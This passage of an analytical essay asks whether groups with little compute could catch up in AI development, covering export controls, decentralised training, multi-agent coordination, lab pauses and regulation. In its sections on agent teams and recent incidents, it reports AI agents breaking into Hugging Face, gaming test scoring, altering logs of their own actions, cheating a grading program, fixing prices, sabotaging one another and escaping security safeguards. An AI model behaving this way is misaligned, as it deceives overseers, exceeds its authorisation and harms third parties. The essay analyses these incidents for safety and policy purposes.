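The regulators knew little about these projects. Only 28 of the 377 data-centre companies they had asked about water and power use replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). After Abbott's order, the grid operator postponed the study that would determine how much power the first group of applicants could have. By mid-August, the state planned to audit up to 300 projects on a new timetable (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026). Developers could probably avoid the pause by generating all their own power or by building in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside the main grid (The National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026).

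A pause on new connections favours companies that are already connected. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 megawatts in November, while a company new to the state would have had to wait for the audit.

### Export controls

A government can also decide who gets chips without owning any. American rules require a licence to sell chips above certain performance levels to China, and they also restrict sales of chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory. The rules can apply to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so firms in Taiwan and South Korea have to follow them.

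The restrictions on machines and memory limit China's ability to make its own substitutes. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects this gap to last through 2030. For now, memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, but with less than 4 per cent of the computing capacity. About half of Huawei's chips use slower memory that is easier to get. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

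Chinese companies can still train large models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Huawei's best chip has about half the processing power of an H100. Even if all of Meituan's chips were that good, their combined processing power would be about 2 per cent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

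In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls and began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, an older chip. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Since an H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, a million of them would have exceeded Huawei's output for the year, about 880,000 H100-equivalents.

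Few sales seem to have followed. Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers could use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to operations abroad. A Chinese laboratory that wanted these chips therefore needed the consent of two governments.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Export controls have made compute scarcer in China but have not stopped its laboratories from getting it.

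### Training over the internet

People without a large data centre could try to pool many small ones, but communication is the main difficulty. Usually, each computer holds a copy of the model and uses its own batch of examples to work out how the parameters should change. All the computers then exchange these changes before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take about 5,000 years over ordinary home internet connections.

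Developers can greatly reduce the communication. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each computer works through up to 500 batches alone before it exchanges the accumulated changes, so it communicates up to 500 times less often. Rounding each change to 4 bits instead of 32 makes the messages eight times smaller. Together these steps would cut the 5,000 years to a little over one, and the computers can send much of the data while they continue to calculate.

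The savings reduce efficiency because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If the pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as one data centre to get the same result. Each participant also needs enough memory for the entire model, which excludes almost everyone, according to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*. Macrocosmos, which develops such networks, instead splits a model of about 100 billion parameters among its participants, so each holds as little as a single layer.

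The runs are still small. By the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 calculations. Training Grok 4, the largest known run of any kind, used about 5 × 10^26 according to Epoch AI, roughly 800 to 8,000 times as many. By a common rule of thumb, fully training a model the size of Orion-100B would take about 10^24 calculations, still hundreds of times fewer than Grok 4. The gap to the current frontier is probably larger, since Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and laboratories rarely disclose how much compute they use.

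Dispersed training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but does not expect them to do so this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the number used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent. The equipment in its network is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could do a training run six times the size of Grok 4's. But Bitcoin pays its participants automatically, whereas participants in a training network would have to be convinced that the finished model will earn enough to cover their costs.

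A dispersed training run needs at least as much coordination as a run in one building. All participants have to follow the same protocol, and somebody has to choose the model, the data and when to stop. Prime Intellect used a network of more than 800 computers to improve its model INTELLECT-2, but went back to centralised computing for the larger INTELLECT-3.

These methods may help the big companies most. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteer networks from large firms that train one model across several of their own sites. A company that cannot get enough electricity in one place could put smaller data centres near power plants with spare capacity, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes. That would ease the power shortage, but the same company would still own all the chips.

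### Downloading, copying and renting

A group can avoid the training run by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, with an average gap of eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag in months depends heavily on how fast the leading models improve. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year before their progress sped up, and at that rate gaining eight points would take more than six months.

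The measured lag also leaves out models that laboratories have finished but not released, such as the three METR examined at Anthropic. And benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. This is impressive for a small developer, but those benchmarks leave out much of the work that AI research involves.

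Anyone who downloads a model can run and adapt it, but still needs chips to do research with it. A group with 1 per cent of the leader's chips could run only about 1 per cent as many copies of a model of the same size. The group would also need a richer company to keep publishing its models.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a cheap way to copy skills visible in those answers, such as working through a mathematical proof. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese firms make up half of their 13-month disadvantage this way suggests it works well. But the answers do not contain the stronger model's parameters or the methods its developers used to train it. Distillation is also impossible if the developer keeps its best model to itself, and the copier has less to learn as it catches up.

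Renting compute gives a group far more, because it can then train any model it likes. OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders while owning very little hardware. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which belongs to its rival SpaceXAI. Chinese companies can rent too, since American rules stop them from buying the most advanced chips but not from using them remotely, as LaC News24 notes.

Renting can also be affordable. If H100s ran at 30 per cent of their maximum speed, repeating a run of Grok 4's size would take about 235 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, this would cost about $470 million, which many governments could pay. But that covers only the final run, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments. A tenant also doesn't control the chips. The owner can raise the price or let the contract run out, and a government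 can order the owner to stop renting to the tenant.

### A group with 1 per cent of the compute

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days. If the leading laboratory trains a model in 100 days, another group using the same methods with 1 per cent of the compute would need 10,000 days, or 27.4 years.

The group would do better to wait for more efficient algorithms. If it waits s years before starting, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it finishes after

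s + 27.4 / g^s

years. The total is smallest when the run itself lasts 1/ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 3, that is about 11 months. Epoch AI similarly finds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. The table uses the range of three to six for yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency that Genewein and colleagues give.

| What improves each year | Wait before starting | Length of the run | Total |
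|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 27.4 years | 27.4 years |
| Algorithms, threefold | 3.1 years | 0.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Algorithms, sixfold | 2.2 years | 0.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Algorithms, threefold, and the group's compute, fivefold | 1.6 years | 0.4 years | 2.0 years |

Better algorithms reduce the 27 years to three or four, but if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, the leader's run after four years will use 625 times as much compute as the one the group has just matched. To stay about two years behind, the group would have to increase its compute fivefold every year, as in the last row.

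Fairly soon after a leading developer trains a model, others can get enough compute to repeat the training run. Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time OpenAI took for one. By the end of 2025, less than three years after GPT-4's release, a tenant renting a seventieth of the site could have repeated the run in about three months.

The table probably overstates the small group's prospects. It assumes the group learns of every new method immediately, which secretive laboratories would try to prevent. It also assumes small runs gain as much from better algorithms as large ones do, but Epoch AI suspects that they may not.

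### Who could go it alone

Each of the five American laboratories has enough compute to attempt the path without the others. Google comes closest to self-sufficiency because it designs its own chips and owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it still relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic could continue only as long as the owners of the chips they use let them.

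China, by contrast, had only about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if the 660,000 smuggled in were a third of its compute. That is slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. Chinese companies would have had to pool nearly all their compute to match one American laboratory, and they probably wouldn't have done so without direction from the state. A country trying to catch up may therefore need unified coordination that the leader does not, unless better software can make up for the shortage of compute.

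Volunteers, universities and most other countries can follow a few years behind the leaders. They could get to superintelligence first only if they found a new paradigm that needs far less compute, or if the leaders stopped.

The concentration of compute lets a few laboratories do without a common plan, but it would also make it easier for governments to impose a plan on them. The American, Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese governments could together stop the supply of advanced chips to almost anyone. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is based largely on satellite images and permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

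If chip deliveries to a laboratory stopped, it would keep the chips it already had but soon fall behind rivals who were still buying. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, about 60 per cent of all AI compute ever sold was sold in the past year.

Control over chips gets less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a run that takes a leading developer's whole cluster today will take about 1 per cent of it in a little over four years. Inspectors who watched only the largest sites would then miss many groups capable of such a run. To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw published research on more efficient methods, but that would mean policing ideas, which are much harder to find than data centres.

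## Can AI systems supply the coordination that people lack?

Inspecting data centres, negotiating limits and managing a research programme all take coordination, and people are slow at it. AI systems could do some of this work, but how much depends on whom they work for. Copies of one model working for a single laboratory share an aim, at least in theory, while agents working for rival owners have to compete or bargain. An AI can suggest terms to negotiating governments, but the governments still decide whether to accept them.

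### Copies of one model

A company can pursue a plan that no single employee fully understands. Philosophers call such a group a group agent. Genewein and colleagues think that many AGI systems could form one, for example a fully automated company, and solve problems too large for any single member. Each system can process only a limited amount of text at once, but the group could divide a problem and assign each part to the system best suited to it. The group might then outperform large human organisations even if none of its members were better than a person.

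Easier communication could also let such a company have fewer layers of management than a human one. A human manager can follow the work of only a few people, so information passes up through layers of managers, and some of it is lost at each layer. If every manager oversees ten people, a firm with 30,000 workers needs five layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee directly.

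That would still require a lot of reading. If 30,000 agents each wrote 500 words a day, the chief executive would receive 15 million words a day. A model that can hold 750,000 words at once could take in a twentieth of that. It could have copies of itself summarise the rest, but those copies would amount to a new layer of management.

Genewein and colleagues also describe cooperative self-improvement, in which a group gets better by dividing its work more finely. Specialists need less compute for the same work, and the group uses the freed compute to run more agents, which can specialise further. Similarly, Einstein could work on relativity only because other people grew his food. If each round of specialisation cut the compute per agent by a fifth, the group could grow by a quarter per round on the same chips and roughly double in three rounds, without any change to the underlying model.

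But each round would need a new source of savings, and today's agents barely specialise. They are usually copies of one general model with different instructions, and most of their gains come from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether cooperative self-improvement will matter much for AI.

### Why 1,000 agents are not 1,000 times faster

Working in parallel has a limit, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If a share s of a job has to happen in strict sequence and n agents divide the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

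1 / (s + (1−s)/n)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 days, and five of those days are spent on steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. A thousand agents can finish the other 95 days of work in a little over two hours, but the sequential steps still take five days. The whole job is done about 20 times faster, and a million agents would hardly improve on that.

| Share of the work that is sequential | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Unlimited agents |
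|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 times faster | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 7 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |

Amdahl's law limits what a laboratory gains from adding agents, but not from making them faster. If every agent also thought ten times as fast, the five sequential days would shrink to half a day. This speedup applies only to steps that consist of thinking, not to waiting for a training run to finish.

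The formula's estimate is also optimistic because it leaves out communication overhead. If every agent in a team communicates with every other, eight agents form 28 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160.

### What happens when teams grow

Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern among AI agents that develop applications. Token use per agent (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) was lowest in teams of about eight, and larger teams were less efficient. But total token use kept rising as teams grew, so a team of eight did not necessarily use the fewest tokens to do the job.

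The right way to organise a team of AI agents depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in which agents worked independently, under a central coordinator, as peers, or in a mixture of these. It tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and structures, keeping the tools, prompts and compute the same. Teams performed worse when their structure did not suit the task. More capable models did better on average under every structure, so a laboratory with a poorly organised team could still gain from a better model.

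Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports some of the most informative experiments. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and reviewed one another's findings. The agents, running on the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that searched separately, in places Anthropic had assigned to them, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about a third as many per token.

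Most of that advantage came from the team's freedom to choose where to look. About half of the flaws it found were outside the areas the separate agents were told to search, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. Still, agents in the team built their own tools and began to specialise, which is some evidence that AI agents can develop the kind of division of labour that cooperative self-improvement needs.

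Searching for flaws suits a team because one agent's failure does not spoil another's work. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, where the parts have to fit together. All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether the agents organised themselves, had fixed roles or took orders from a chief executive. With older models, 80 agents proposed 876 or 980 code changes but got few into the finished program, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflict mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files and completed most of their changes.

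Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave four agents partly different facts about a decision with two options, and the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while those on other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, less often than if they had guessed. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the groups' errors came from the discussion.

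Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. In another, agents that shared a limited computer system each tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Similar thinking makes a large group less useful than its size suggests. Suppose many agents estimate the same quantity and average their answers. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of c, n agents are worth only

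n / (1 + (n−1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 agents are worth about ten, and no number of extra copies can bring the total above ten. A laboratory could use several different models or give its agents different information, but it would then lose some of the ease with which identical copies work together.

In the growth equation, the exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. These results suggest that λ is high for searches that split into independent parts and low for work whose parts have to fit together. They don't support a single value of λ for AI research as a whole, and the improvement from older to newer models suggests that any estimate could soon be out of date.

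### Agents that work for rivals

Agents with different owners could coordinate through a market of their own. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues examine what such markets might look like and how to keep them safe. They expect that, without deliberate choices, an agent economy will arise by itself with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash in the agent economy could quickly affect people. Their suggestions include auctions to allocate resources fairly and "mission economies" that direct agents towards a shared goal.

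Prices could coordinate AI agents as they coordinate firms. If a laboratory had spare chips for one night, its agent could auction them to hundreds of other agents, each with information only about what an hour of computing is worth to its own owner. This arrangement is much like Drexler's economy of AI services.

The same market could fail in ways that are hard to foresee from tests of individual agents. Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that groups of agents have failure modes that no single agent's behaviour can explain.

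Collusion is one form of coordination between AI systems. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale cost, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to fix prices almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Regulators enforcing competition law usually look for an agreement between firms, but there was none in this second case.

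Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. If each of 50 agents in a chain has a 2 per cent chance of adding a mistake that nobody catches, the final result has a 36 per cent chance of being right. Deliberate lies are harder to deal with than mistakes. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have worked out which scout to ignore. As the lying increased, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

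Conflicting orders produced the most dramatic failures. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different language, without telling it about the others. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's work, locked one another out and disguised their own programs. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end within four hours.

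With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. In several runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest version, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. One agent looked for a test that would seem fair but favour its own language. Newer models are evidently better at making peace, but a company might not want an agent that concedes so readily to a competitor's agent.

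### An organisation that OpenAI did not plan

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had organised themselves without permission. OpenAI had meant to isolate the tens of thousands of agents in its computer security test from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how they organised.

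Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They asked one another for help, then looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the message board. One of them became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, at times about a tenth of all those on the board. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for claiming a piece of shared work, vetoing a step or calling a halt.

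Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own chances of passing but give the group useful information. An isolated agent could not have run these experiments, so they are good evidence that the agents gained something by organising. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

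The group was much worse at choosing its goals. It never found a general way to fool the scoring system. It spent much of its effort trying to get past a check that OpenAI had not switched on, because the agents had read about it and believed it was in use. The agents also duplicated work and quarrelled, and METR finds it hard to tell how much the coordination helped or distracted them.

OpenAI saw the group's competence as part of the problem. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so on a small scale.

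They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take a person about 29 working weeks. METR had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. People overseeing a group like this will therefore depend on other AI systems, which they also have to check.

### A mathematics conference that went wrong

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a simulated conference of 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that were supposed to cooperate. The agents had 71 mathematical problems to solve and could use a noticeboard, private messages and a shared library that automatically stored every solution the grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating.

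Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents had solved 37 problems correctly after 57 minutes. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the grading program, and others found its false proofs in the library and copied the method. 27 minutes later, the program had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
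| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then joined in |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, warned others or reported the flaw |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept trying to solve problems honestly |

The rules of the conference encouraged cheating. Once one agent's solution was accepted, the problem closed to everyone else, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a cheat. Some converts reasoned that the threat of punishment must be a bluff, since nobody had punished the cheats. The whistleblowers could not remove false proofs or penalise anyone, and no human was reading their complaints. tbreak quotes the paper as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

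The experiment provides little evidence of how much cooperation helps with mathematics. The problems ranged from simple exercises to unsolved questions, so the first 37 may have been the easy ones. The experiment also did not compare the results with those of agents working alone.

The experiment with DeepMind agents is more informative about control. The library that spread the false proofs also let a quarter of the agents discover the fraud. Paglieri and colleagues therefore want to give agents open channels, ways to settle disputes and penalties that increase with repeated offences. The same behaviour appeared in independent runs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. That makes a fluke unlikely, but all the agents ran on one model, and agents on another might split differently. In OpenAI's incident, very few agents refused to take part.

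Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe on their own are often unsafe as a group. In a laboratory that automates its research, this could slow progress as well as reduce safety. Agents that pursued high scores instead of real improvements might fill the laboratory's records with false results as quickly as the conference agents filled their library, and the laboratory could use months of computing time building on them.

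### Helping people to agree

Rival governments have no common superior, unlike AI agents inside a laboratory, which follow one owner's instructions. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that two states can fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both, partly because each has reasons to hide its strength and intentions, and partly because neither can be sure the other will keep its word. AI might help with both problems.

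The best-known experiment on AI mediation is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted statements that the group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. In a study of more than 5,000 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

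This is useful evidence that AI can find wording that people with different views accept. But the AI's margin over human mediators was small, and participants didn't have to give anything up to accept a statement. A government that signs a limit on AI development might lose a military advantage.

AI can also bargain well for one side. In 2022 Meta tested Cicero, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then move in secret. Over 40 online games it scored more than twice the human average. Park and colleagues (2024) pointed out that it sometimes broke promises to other players. Better negotiators on both sides might find good terms faster, but they might also be better at deceiving each other.

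Verification deals more directly with broken promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six largely separate ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. These include security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. The technical methods need substantial research before anyone could rely on them.

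An AI could help by examining secrets that neither side would show a human inspector. Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose a model that both parties trust, which runs on a sealed computer and reveals only what they have agreed to share. For example, two laboratories could let it read their training records and learn only whether either had exceeded a limit. Both would have to trust the model, the computer and the records. The July incident, in which agents tried to alter their own records, is a reason not to assume that the records are accurate.

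The race between teams A and B shows how good such checks would have to be. Suppose both have promised to take every precaution, and their enmity, e, is 0.5. Keeping the promise is worth 0.5 to B. If B secretly cuts its safety to just under 0.7 and A doesn't find out in time, B wins, which is worth almost 0.7 to it. If A does find out in time, the open race resumes, which is worth only 0.3 to B. B therefore does better by keeping the promise once the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. With an enmity of 0.8, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent.

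If e is 1, the threat of a new race does not deter B at all, so A would have to offer B a share of the gains in return for cooperating. An AI could help them work out the size of that share, but B would also have to believe that A would still hand it over once A had a superintelligence and B could no longer force A to do so.

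## Would rivals hold back, or stop one another?

Even a laboratory with enough chips and capable artificial researchers will not reach superintelligence if its managers decide to stop, a government makes them stop, or a hostile state wrecks its computers. Genewein and colleagues include "deliberate slowdown" among their seven bottlenecks. They expect it to come from misuse, a serious accident, military or political abuse, or a backlash against AI's effects on society. A large accident could make further scaling politically impossible even if it remained technically feasible.

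They weigh this against the pressure to compete. A country that slows down alone may lose business and military strength, and developers can move to wherever the rules are weakest. In 2015, Allan Dafoe, one of Genewein's co-authors, compared rivalry among states to natural selection. States that adopt powerful technologies survive and expand, while those that refuse lose influence. But such selection usually takes decades. If the last stage of AI development takes only a year or two, a careful company or country may well last until the end of it. Over such a short period, leaders' responses to accidents and to each other matter more.

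### Companies that stopped on their own

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its main promise to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version drops that commitment when Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Only one company can be far ahead, so if every laboratory adopted this rule, at most one would have to pause.

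The pauses later that year came after accidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, it later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

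In August, Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had caused break-ins of their own during badly configured tests, so it had reason to stop whether or not a rival did.

OpenAI's broadest pause began in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* says the pause covered training and evaluation of most of the company's capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press also linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters'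 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A company that shelves a release loses sales, but it can still use the model for research unless it stops that too.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, this time without an accident prompting the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the decision proactive. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to UA.News'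 *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

Outsiders cannot check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. In a filing of 26 October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month. The blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

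### What the pauses did to the pace

Anthropic kept going when OpenAI paused. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October, the same months in which OpenAI was pausing work. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November.

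At a staff meeting in September, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At the end of November, OpenAI was still complaining that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* quotes OpenAI as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is unclear how much OpenAI lost, because a company can use chips from a paused training run to serve customers, and Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

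The delays are also small next to the acceleration METR measured. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic makes an extra 0.9 years of progress every year. If all its research stopped for six weeks, it would lose about 0.22 years of progress, or a quarter of that gain. The real loss should be smaller, since only pretraining has stopped.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has a similarly modest effect. The company finished its three unreleased models roughly six weeks apart. At that rate, its researchers would be without the newest model about a third of the time, and they could use the previous one meanwhile.

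Accidents have led companies to pause for weeks without any agreement, even after one of them had weakened its formal promise. A worse accident might lead to longer pauses. But if a company's rivals carry on, its pause mainly changes who reaches superintelligence first.

### What binds anyone

Agreements and laws could make several companies stop together. The table lists the main ones that existed by early December 2026.

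| Step | Who takes part | What it asks of them | How anyone enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Employees of AI companies | Nothing, since it is a request to the US government | Nobody does |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access for outside evaluators, much like an employee's | Publicity |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | Nobody does, since it is voluntary |
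| US–China dialogue | Both governments | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Nobody does |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful models | Fines and withdrawal from the EU market |
| California and New York laws | Developers of the largest models | Published safety plans and incident reports | Civil penalties |

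The employees' letter helped start the public debate in July, but the employees asked only for tools for slowing down, so a government could grant their whole request without slowing anyone down.

Companies have done more about embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei writes in his second essay that Anthropic has since begun working with them. The evaluators could tell the public that a company had broken a promise, but they cannot make it stop. The outside auditors that the White House accord calls for should also make it easier to see what the companies are doing, but they do not limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

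The United States and China announced their dialogue in September and planned another exchange by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. An agreement on how fast to develop AI would be a much larger step. Lifland thinks the United States could make such an agreement more likely by pausing first to show China it was serious, though China might also see the pause as a chance to catch up.

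The European and state laws are binding, but they mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it has no power over a training run in Indiana. EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News (2026) reports that developers have had to register since November.

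Amodei wants a federal law that would go much further, letting regulators block a release, a training run or even a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He argues that voluntary measures are not enough because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, partly over whether federal rules would override state rules. OpenAI has not explained what role government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

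The US government can already restrict access to a company's models without a new law. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models, as Fortune (2026) reports. These orders limited who could use finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. They still show that the government can act within weeks when it considers a model dangerous.

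### Why rivals cannot simply agree

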